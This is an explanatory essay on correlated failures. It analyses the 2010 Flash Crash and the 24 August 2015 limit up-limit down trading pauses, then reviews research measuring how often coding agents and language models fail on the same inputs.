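The crash began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract represents $50 times the index, or about $55,000 at that day's prices. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, so that if shares fall, a gain on the contracts offsets some of the loss. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that the E-mini has the highest dollar volume of any US share-index product. It trades only on Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

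Liquidity is the amount that people can trade without moving the price much. Globex keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and a seller takes the highest bids first. If buyers are bidding for 500 contracts at each price level, a sale of 1,000 uses up two levels. At 50 contracts per level, the same sale uses up 20 levels and pushes the price down by almost five index points. On 6 May, worry about the European debt crisis had already reduced the bids. The value of standing offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time.

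At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program that split the sale into small orders, with a target of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

This 9% target was a per-instance limit, which the seller applied to its own trading. It set no maximum number of contracts per minute and no price below which selling would stop. It looks prudent because a busy market can usually absorb more sales than a quiet one. The same company had made one other sale of at least 75,000 contracts in the preceding year, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about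 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

### How the selling limit loosened

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long. Together they accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the mutual fund company for the remaining buyers. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in that time, more than a third of the total volume. As the volume rose, so did the number of contracts the seller's limit allowed it to sell, even though longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed those it had already sold.

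Trading volumes from Kirilenko and colleagues give an idea of how far the limit moved. Over the previous three days, about 2.4 million E-minis changed hands in an average 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that volume, a 9% limit allows about 530 sales a minute, and an order for 75,000 takes around two hours and 20 minutes. To finish in 20 minutes, the program had to average 3,750 sales a minute, seven times as many.

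A simple model shows how a seller's own orders can loosen such a limit. Suppose other people trade 6,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract from the large seller changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. If V is the volume in one minute, the seller sells 0.09V contracts in the next, and each adds k trades, so the volume in that next minute is 6,000 + 0.09kV.

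| Trades per contract sold (k) | Allowed sales, minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 10 | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 589 | 593 | 593 | 593 |
| 5 | 540 | 783 | 892 | 981 | 982 |
| 10 | 540 | 1,026 | 1,463 | 3,517 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 540 | 1,123 | 1,753 | 7,823 | None |

If each contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, the limit hardly moves. If contracts change hands ten times, the permitted rate rises to ten times its starting value, even though nobody new wants to own them. Above about 11 trades per contract (1 divided by 0.09), there is no ceiling. The real market was more complicated, and nobody has published a value of k for that afternoon. But the model shows that a limit based on volume can rise because of the sales it is meant to restrain.

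Several sellers following the same rule would make this worse. Three sellers that each kept to 9% would together sell 27% of the previous minute's volume. The ceiling would then disappear once contracts changed hands about four times, even though every seller stayed within its limit.

The program's selling rate followed volume more closely than price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the market's low, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 p.m., at roughly 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. Because the limit depended on the previous minute's volume, the burst of trading just before the low mostly increased the program's sales after it.

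### Prudent rules that removed the buyers

High-frequency traders also limited their holdings. As a group they usually held no more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts, a sensible limit for firms that profit from many small trades and do not want to bet on the direction of the market. Once they neared their limits, they had to sell before they could buy more, and they often sold to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The traders' limits thus helped to produce the high volume that allowed the seller to sell more.

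By then, bids for the E-mini had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. The price dropped 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from E-minis to shares. They bought the now cheaper E-minis and sold equivalent amounts of individual shares or of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500 shares. SPY fell by more than 6% between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m.

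A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. These pauses gave staff time to check whether the prices were errors, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some firms also feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. After pausing, some firms resumed trading on less generous terms, and a significant number left the market completely.

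Any one of these firms could have withdrawn without much effect. Suppose 20 firms each offer to buy 500 shares of a company near the current price. If one leaves, a customer can still sell 9,500 shares near that price. If 19 leave because they all pause after a 5% fall, a customer selling 2,000 shares at the best available price will find a normal bid for only the first 500. On 6 May some of the remaining orders reached stub quotes, which are absurd prices that firms post only to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

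Retail investors' stop-loss orders added to the selling. A stop-loss order is meant to limit the owner's loss by selling a share automatically once its price drops to a chosen level. Many of these orders were triggered just as buyers were disappearing. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but they did not cancel smaller losses, such as a sale at half the 2:40 price.

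Different people had written these rules in different programs, but the rules had much the same effect. The crash is therefore better evidence about shared reactions than about shared code, although traders using the same language model could share both.

### A five-second pause for everyone

The E-mini stopped falling when CME's stop logic, a circuit breaker for a whole market, halted trading in it. Stop logic checks whether a chain of stop orders is about to push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. If so, Globex stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

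CME's chief executive told regulators the following month that the index future fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the halt, as several traders sold 1,100 contracts between them (Donohue, 2010, *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*). Stop orders for about 400 contracts, worth some $21 million, drove the last six points of the fall in five thousandths of a second. Trading halted at 2:45:28 p.m. with the future at 1,056. It resumed at 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

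The halt applied to everyone trading the E-mini, including the mutual fund company and the high-frequency traders, so no one had to identify a faulty trader first. It gave buyers time to return before more stop orders could execute. The mutual fund company then sold faster than before while the price rose, so its rate of selling cannot by itself explain the fall, and the number of buyers also mattered.

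The pause probably helped, and the regulators credited it, but a single event is not enough to tell how much. Very low prices attract buyers even without a pause. SPY began to rise at about the same time without a comparable halt, though arbitrage with the E-mini may have raised its price.

Some individual shares kept falling after a halt that covered only part of the market. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in shares that moved sharply, but other venues could keep trading them. Donohue reports that the exchange's pause for the consulting firm Accenture began at 2:46:10, and that the share traded at one cent elsewhere at 2:47:54. Procter & Gamble also reached its low after its pause began. He cites 3M as well, but by his timings it reached its low almost five minutes before its pause. He attributes the continued falls to orders moving to less liquid venues, whereas E-mini traders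 had no other venue.

The stock market already had a market-wide halt, with thresholds at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. But the Dow fell by just under 10%, at a time of day when only a 20% fall would have triggered the halt, so this fleet-wide limit was too loose to help. Within weeks, regulators approved five-minute halts for individual stocks whose price moved 10% in five minutes.

### What the transaction records show

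Kirilenko and colleagues studied the E-mini using confidential records of every regular trade from 3 to 6 May. The records identified the accounts on both sides of each trade and covered more than 15,000 accounts. The researchers picked out the accounts that traded often but kept their holdings small on the three days before the crash. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price.

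Before the crash, the high-frequency accounts tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell during seconds when it was falling. This pattern did not change when prices collapsed. The market makers usually bought as prices fell and sold as they rose, but their pattern changed during the crash.

The finding suggests that the high-frequency programs did not break down, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 version of their paper that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of other participants. Behaviour that is harmless in a normal market can do damage when few bids are left. Testing each program on the previous three days would have given little warning, because the programs were already behaving the same way.

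The records also show that the intermediaries could absorb little of the selling. The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and the market makers never more than 1,500. In the 13 minutes from 2:32 p.m., traders reducing their exposure for the day sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing it bought only about 50,000. The difference of about 30,000 was several times what the two groups were prepared to hold. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time, bought most of these contracts.

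The two accounts are not fully independent. The regulators based part of their description of the E-mini on an early draft of this paper, and some of its authors had worked for the CFTC. Agreement between the accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected to the attention on the large seller. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the seller sold more than half of them while the market was rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME had an interest in defending its market and a customer's right to hedge in it, but its figures are consistent with the regulators'.

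The low share during the steepest fall may partly reflect the delay built into the rule. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5% of the later one's. Share of volume is also a poor measure of selling pressure when fast traders are passing the same contracts around. The company sold 35,000 contracts before the low. That was about 44% of net selling by traders reducing their exposure, and more than the 30,000-contract gap between those traders' net selling and the buyers' net buying. The 1.3% figure therefore greatly understates the order's importance, though this does not prove that the market would have held up without the order, because some people bought only after the price had fallen.

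Accounts of the selling program also differed. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the program belonged to the broker, Barclays Capital, and had handled much larger trades without similar trouble. Eric Hunsader of the market data firm Nanex, which had obtained data on the trade, told him that the program clearly took price into account. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed both the seller and the broker and stood by its description. Even if the program did consider price, it still sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as the market fell.

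Later research gave more weight to how trading was divided between markets. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who argue that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If so, buyers in one market could no longer support prices in the other. They also cite Madhavan, who found that the funds that traded at stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was spread across more venues. These studies help to explain why the damage was so uneven and so severe in some securities, but not how much of the initial fall came from the large order.

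In April 2015 the authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader whom the CFTC accused of contributing to the crash (Fox Business, *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*). The case concerned spoofing, the practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. Large fake sell orders can make other traders expect prices to fall, and Globex showed everyone the orders at the ten nearest price levels on each side. After the arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated its view that the futures market had not caused the crash but offered to look at new information.

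The transaction study cannot show how much Sarao's orders mattered, because its data include only orders that led to trades. Whether he broke the law is a separate question from how far he moved prices that afternoon. His orders could have worsened an existing shortage of buyers even if the crash would have happened without them.

These disputes rule out any confident claim that one order, or high-frequency trading alone, caused the crash. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already concluded from the joint report that there was "no one culprit". The disputes do not undermine the finding that volume was a bad guide to liquidity, so a limit tied to volume allowed the most selling when it should have allowed less. No one in the disputes denies that firms withdrew from the stock market together, each for sensible reasons of its own. The evidence that the five-second pause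 helped is weaker, because it rests mainly on timing and some of it comes from the exchange that designed the pause.

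## 24 August 2015: halts on single securities, all at once

The five-minute halts that regulators approved after the crash of May 2010 applied to one stock at a time. In April 2013, US exchanges began replacing them with a more refined rule called limit up-limit down, which now covers nearly every listed share and fund. The rule is a per-instance limit because each security has its own price band and stops trading if it leaves that band, regardless of how other securities are trading. On 24 August 2015, during the first market-wide shock since its introduction, the rule triggered 1,278 trading pauses.

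### A price band for each security

The band centres on a reference price, the average price of the security's trades over the previous five minutes. For a heavily traded stock priced above $3, the band extends 5% each way. In an example from the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a stock with a reference price of $25.00 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. The exchanges sit on the committee, which administers the rule.

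If the lowest offer to sell this stock drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the offers at that price or the sellers withdraw them within that time, trading continues as normal. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading on every venue for at least five minutes, then restarts trading with an auction. Most limit states end without a pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses.

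Because the reference price follows the market, a stock can lose 20% in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. Less-traded securities have a wider band of 10%. In 2015 both bands were twice as wide during the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the trading day.

### How traders keep a fund's price near the value of its holdings

More than 80% of the pauses on 24 August were in exchange-traded products. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a collection of assets, such as the shares in an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange all day. SPY, which fell along with the E-mini in 2010, is an ETF.

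An ETF's price can differ from the value of its holdings, but the two stay close because traders profit from gaps between them. Suppose a fund trades at $99.50 a share while the holdings behind each share are worth $100. A trader can buy the fund, sell the same holdings for $100 and keep the 50 cents. Large dealers called authorised participants can also return fund shares to the issuer in exchange for the holdings. Buying by these traders and dealers raises the fund's price until the gap is too small to profit from.

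The trade depends on knowing what the holdings are worth and being able to sell them. The SEC's chair warned, according to Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD*, that a fund can trade far from its implied value if the market for its holdings becomes disorderly or these traders stop trading.

### The opening on 24 August

Share prices had fallen sharply in Asia overnight. In December, SEC staff published a research note on the day's trading, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary. Before the New York market opened, the E-mini fell 5%, the most its rules allowed, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it had been down as much as 7.8%, and by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

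That day, 320 exchange-traded products, about a fifth of the total, fell more than 20% below the previous close, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016). Fewer than one in twenty NYSE-listed stocks fell that far. The shares in the S&P 500 were together never down more than about 8%, so a fund that held them and fell 20% would have been trading about 13% below the value of its holdings.

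Stop-loss orders turned such gaps into lasting losses, because they sold at prices that had mostly recovered by midday. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, said in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (InvestmentNews, 2016) that orders meant to sell his clients' funds after a 15% fall sold them after a 30% fall.

Many securities paused repeatedly. According to the SEC's figures, 1,058 of the 1,278 pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 were in other securities, so between 328 and 547 securities paused. On NYSE's Arca exchange, which lists most of these products, 79 of them paused at least five times each. Some accounts, such as InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, mistakenly give 1,278 as the number of securities that paused.

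A typical day at the time had 39 pauses. If pauses occurred independently at that rate, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about six and would almost never exceed 65.

### Why stopped securities made the others harder to price

NYSE opens its stocks partly by hand on volatile days so that staff can find a price that balances buyers and sellers. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, but the funds that held those companies had all begun trading electronically at 9:30. Market makers in the funds had to value stocks that were not yet trading on their main exchange.

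Suppose a fund holds 100 stocks in equal amounts and 20 of them have no current price. A market maker thinks each of the 20 is typically 10% away from its last price. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the fund's value is uncertain by about 0.45%. If all 20 stocks have fallen by 10%, the fund is worth 2% less than the last prices imply. A firm that usually trades on gaps of a few hundredths of a percent will then bid much lower or stop bidding. The lower bids push the fund towards the edge of its price band, and once trading in it pauses, traders can no longer use it to price or hedge similar funds.

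Market makers told NYSE's researchers that they had wanted to buy more during the fall but that several safeguards hindered them. Futures on the main indices were at their own price limits as the stock market opened, so firms could not readily use them as a hedge. Firms' internal risk limits blocked new orders until someone overrode the limits by hand. Some trading programs treated the extreme prices as data errors and shut down. Restrictions on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, took effect in more than 2,000 securities and made hedging even harder. As in 2010, safeguards that each made sense alone all took effect within minutes of each other. The number of SPY shares on offer at the best prices was nearly 80% below its July level.

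The pauses also slowed the recovery. The bands narrowed at 9:45, so a fund could fall through wide bands and then climb back through narrow ones. A fund that opened at $100 with a 10% band could pause at $90 and again at $81. From $81 with a 5% band, it would pause four times before it got back to $100, at about $85, $89, $94 and $98, if each auction reopened it at the price where it had stopped. One market maker called this pattern "elevator down" and "stairs up". More than 60% of the day's pauses happened as prices rose, and Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, expected regulators to reconsider whether the bands should treat rises and falls alike.

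Arca's auctions could reopen a fund only within a set distance of its last price. SEC staff concluded that these limits held back the rebound in prices and may have caused further pauses, as Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reported.

It is less clear how much missing prices contributed to the initial fall. Only 58 of the pauses were in actively traded company shares, so late openings probably left more prices missing than pauses did. But late openings don't explain everything, because QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37 even though every stock it held had opened on time. Wilson and colleagues use this to argue that late openings were at most a secondary cause. The example supports their argument well, although NYSE has an interest in that conclusion because the late openings were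 its own.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares SPY, Vanguard's VOO and iShares' IVV, three funds that track the S&P 500 and hold essentially the same shares. The prices of SPY and VOO followed the E-mini fairly closely. IVV's price moved far from it, and trading in IVV paused twice. Between the two pauses, the gap between IVV's buying and selling prices reached more than 250 times its usual size. Prices were missing for the same shares in all three funds, so something specific to trading in IVV must explain the difference. The pauses may have contributed, but trading in IVV was already disrupted before the first one.

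### Which funds paused

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for features that distinguished the funds that paused from those that did not. They started with all 1,569 US-listed ETFs, then removed those with too little trading data and those in a category made up mainly of leveraged funds, which have unusual price bands. Of the 926 that remained, 231 paused at least once, and 180 of these first paused before 9:45.

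For each fund they measured how much trading volume rose in the first hour compared with the four previous Mondays, how far the number of shares on offer fell in the first minute, and how strongly the fund's daily returns correlated with those of the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days. They then ranked the funds on each measure and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

Funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in shares on offer were five times as likely as those with the smallest. Correlation with the S&P 500 was the strongest predictor, with the most correlated quarter of funds 21 times as likely to pause as the least correlated quarter.

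The economists also fitted linear regressions, which estimate the effect of one feature while holding others fixed. When they adjusted only for the width of the price band, a fund with a correlation of 1 was 34 percentage points more likely to pause than a fund with a correlation of 0. The difference was still 28 points after they also adjusted for the volume jump, the drop in shares on offer and several other features. The results were nearly identical when they used other US share indices.

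This is good evidence that pauses were concentrated in funds exposed to the same shock, though correlation may partly just indicate what a fund owned. Among the more heavily traded funds, 51% of those holding US shares paused, compared with 7% of international funds and 4% of bond and commodity funds. SPY and VOO never paused, even though their correlations were almost exactly 1. The full regression explained only about a fifth of the variation in pausing.

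The volume result is harder to interpret because the first hour includes trading after most of the pauses, so the pauses themselves could have changed the volume. They could not have affected the correlations, which use only data from earlier days.

Gerig and Murphy found no consistent link between a fund's usual dollar volume and pausing. But Cornerstone Research, the consultancy behind the SEC's 2017 analysis, found that among 462 ETFs with listed options, only one of the 48 most traded paused, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded. (The SEC's covering memo lists 90 funds as not pausing, but Cornerstone's counts show that 90 did pause.) Cornerstone measured volume in shares and did not adjust for other differences between the funds, which may explain why its result differs from Gerig and Murphy's.

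### The market-wide halt that did not trip

Regulators had also revised the market-wide limit that was too loose to be triggered in 2010. It now measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop all share trading for 15 minutes, unless they happen late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) adds that a halt in all listed stocks also stops trading in over-the-counter shares, which trade away from the exchanges.

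On 24 August the shares in SPY fell 8% at trading prices, but the published S&P 500 fell only 5.2% and the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip. The index generally uses prices from the exchange where each company is listed. Until NYSE opened a stock, the index counted it at Friday's closing price, even if it was already trading for less elsewhere. If stocks that make up 40% of an index have not opened and the rest are down 8%, the published fall is 4.8%. The late openings, a safeguard for single stocks, thus kept the full fall out of the index that the market-wide breaker relies on.

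A halt might not have been an improvement. If the breaker had tripped at 9:34, trading would have stopped until 9:49, by which time NYSE had opened most of its large stocks and market makers could have valued the funds properly. But SPY recovered by 9:40 without a halt, and a halt would have made its owners wait longer to trade. The threat of a halt also did some harm. Market makers told NYSE's researchers that they held back partly because the market was close to the 7% threshold and they feared a halt would leave them stuck with what they had bought.

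The breaker first tripped under these thresholds in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time all share trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days. The breaker may have helped, since the fall never reached the 13% threshold and on 18 March the market closed above the level at which it had halted. But on 12 and 16 March it closed well below that level. These closing prices are weak evidence either way, because nobody can observe the same four days without a halt. A clearer advantage of a market-wide halt is that it stops trading in a fund and its holdings together, so no one has to price one without the other.

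Wilson and colleagues suggested studying a combination of the two approaches, in which the whole market halts when enough individual securities have paused. This would have triggered a halt on 24 August, when the number of pauses was extreme and the published index was misleading. It would also have stopped trading in SPY and VOO, which were still tracking the market.

### The case for pausing one security at a time

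The best defence of the single-security rule is that most of the problems that trigger it are isolated. If someone mistypes a large sell order for one company, a pause gives buyers time to notice the low price while trading in thousands of other securities continues. Halting the whole market would be far too disruptive for a problem that arises dozens of times a day.

There is some evidence that the pauses do this job. Moise and Flaherty (2017), both SEC economists, found in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that prices tended to return to the earlier band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses occur during a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. The new rule produced fewer pauses than the earlier single-stock halts in the most traded securities, but more in the rest. It did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, which they used as a rough measure of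 trades at clearly mistaken prices.

*Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade body, ICI, also argues that the pauses moderated the market's reaction on 24 August. It blames the trouble on reopening, because each exchange followed its own procedure. ICI's members sell ETFs and would rather the exchanges were blamed, but the slow recovery through Arca's auctions supports the argument.

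The exchanges later changed how securities open and reopen. When a security had no opening trade, the rule had taken its first reference price from the midpoint of the opening bids and offers, which could be far from any realistic price. According to an SEC staff memo, the previous day's closing price replaced that midpoint. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis in which this change removed 80–90% of spurious pauses.

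The SEC (2017) approved a new reopening process the following year. Previously, if the listing exchange could not reopen a security within ten minutes, other venues could resume trading it. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* explains that they must now wait for the listing exchange, which widens the range of permitted reopening prices every five minutes until the auction succeeds. No venue can resume trading until it has received new price bands. On 24 August, over 4,000 trades took place outside the bands, mostly immediately after a security opened or reopened. The bands also no longer double in width at the start of the day, which removes the mismatch between their width during the fall and during the recovery.

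These changes address faults exposed that day, but there is little evidence on how well they work under stress. The number of pauses has not fallen. It averaged 43 a day in 2025, although there are now many more funds. The LULD Plan Operating Committee saw no need to adjust the bands further.

Its figures show that pauses still come in clusters. In 2025 one day in ten had more than 75 pauses. If pauses occurred independently at a steady rate of 43 a day, only one day in ten would have more than about 52. The pattern is even clearer among the 1,300 or so most heavily traded funds. Between 9:45 a.m. and the last 25 minutes of trading, they averaged 6.4 limit states a day in total but had none on about nine days in ten, so nearly all of the year's roughly 1,600 must have come on the remaining tenth of days.

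## How often language models fail together: the measurements

The variance formula requires a value for ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two copies, and for AI systems that value has to come from experiments. Using a method that predates language models, researchers give several systems the same inputs, count how often they fail together, and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

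### Programs written apart

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson used this method to test N-version programming, a technique for making software reliable. Several people write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, all the programs run on every input, and the system adopts the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. In the experiment, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs, and the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

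Programs written independently can still have correlated failures, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the standard model of this effect, which Eckhardt and Lee devised. Suppose two independently written programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both programs fail together on one input in 10,000. Now suppose instead that neither program fails on nine-tenths of the inputs, and each has a 10% chance of failing on any input in the remaining tenth. Each program still fails on 1% of inputs, but both fail together on one input in 1,000. The difference between the two joint failure rates is the covariance between the programs' chances of failing.

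Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed a 200-case entry test like the one used in 1986. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If the other 21 had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but the researchers counted 429.

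Most of the faulty programs failed because of the same geometric mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

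Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. About 32% of the groups failed at least once, and those that did averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. This suggests that in nearly all of them, two of the three programs had the same geometric mistake and outvoted the third.

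### Different models, the same wrong answers

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

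On Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against a chance rate of 12.7%. The two results are closer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, at about 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for HuggingFace.

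Kim and colleagues then asked which pairs agreed most. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about seven percentage points and sharing a basic architecture by about eight. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair, while sharing a company added only two points. If this pattern holds, models from different companies will make more similar errors as they improve.

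These figures are best read cautiously because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. Some questions also have faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

Faulty answer keys could also make accurate models look more correlated than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on three questions in 100, and every model gives the true answer to those three. These questions would account for 6% of the supposed errors of a weak model marked wrong on 50 questions, but 30% of those of a strong model marked wrong on ten. Two such strong models would then give the same answer on at least three of their ten supposed errors, even though both answered those three questions correctly.

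Two models can usually agree when both are wrong, yet rarely be wrong together. If each is wrong once in 1,000 questions, they might choose the same wrong answer every time both err, and an operator could still find their failures tolerable.

### How much a majority vote gains

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had models write programs, which avoids the problem of tempting wrong options. They asked twelve models to solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. They discarded programs that failed basic checks and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

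Their first measure compares the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If each fails two tests out of ten, the expected number of shared failures is 0.4. The researchers divide the excess over this figure by its standard deviation, so a score of 0 means no more overlap than chance. Two programs that fail exactly the same two tests out of ten would score 3.0. The average over all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects hard tests rather than anything the models have in common, although joint failures harm an operator whatever their cause.

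The second measure is how much overlapping failures reduce the benefit of voting. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs raised this to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have reached about 95%, so it captured 44% of the possible gain. Voting among three programs captured a similar share, 43%.

| What varied among the five programs | Share of possible gain if they had it in common | Share if they differed |
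|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and some combinations did much better than the average. Five programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash captured 69% of the possible gain. But the harm from adding weaker models to the vote can outweigh the benefit of variety. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and its best pairing with another model reached only 97%.

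Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite. Nogueira and colleagues' manual inspection suggests that this is because the weaker models shared simple errors, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, that the strongest models did not make. On a multiple-choice test, by contrast, the questions that strong models still get wrong may be mostly misleading or faulty. It is therefore unclear whether progress makes models' failures more alike in general or only on certain kinds of test. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models, so their results may not hold for the leading systems of 2026.

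### Copies of one model

These experiments all give every system the same input. In ordinary use, 10,000 copies of a model work on 10,000 different tasks, and if the model errs on 1% of tasks, there will be about 100 scattered errors. The copies fail together when they receive the same input at once, or many inputs that share a feature the model handles badly. The measured overlap helps estimate how many copies would fail in such an event, but not how often such events occur.

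Copies that receive exactly the same input and choose their words without randomness should give the same answer, so their failures would be perfectly correlated. Most operators allow some randomness, and how much this helps depends on whether the model fails on the same questions each time. If it is always wrong on a tenth of the questions and always right on the rest, a majority vote of five copies is also wrong 10% of the time. If each answer instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the question, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

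The table above suggests that many errors are persistent. Nogueira and colleagues used moderate randomness, but voting among programs from one model still achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) draw a similar distinction for models trained repeatedly on one dataset. Fresh randomness helps if an error depends on chance in the training process, but not if the data lack the necessary examples. If one person in 1,000 belongs to some group, a dataset of 1,000 people chosen at random has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. Every model trained on that dataset may then misjudge the group's members. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, so they show how persistent errors can arise but not how common such errors are in language models.

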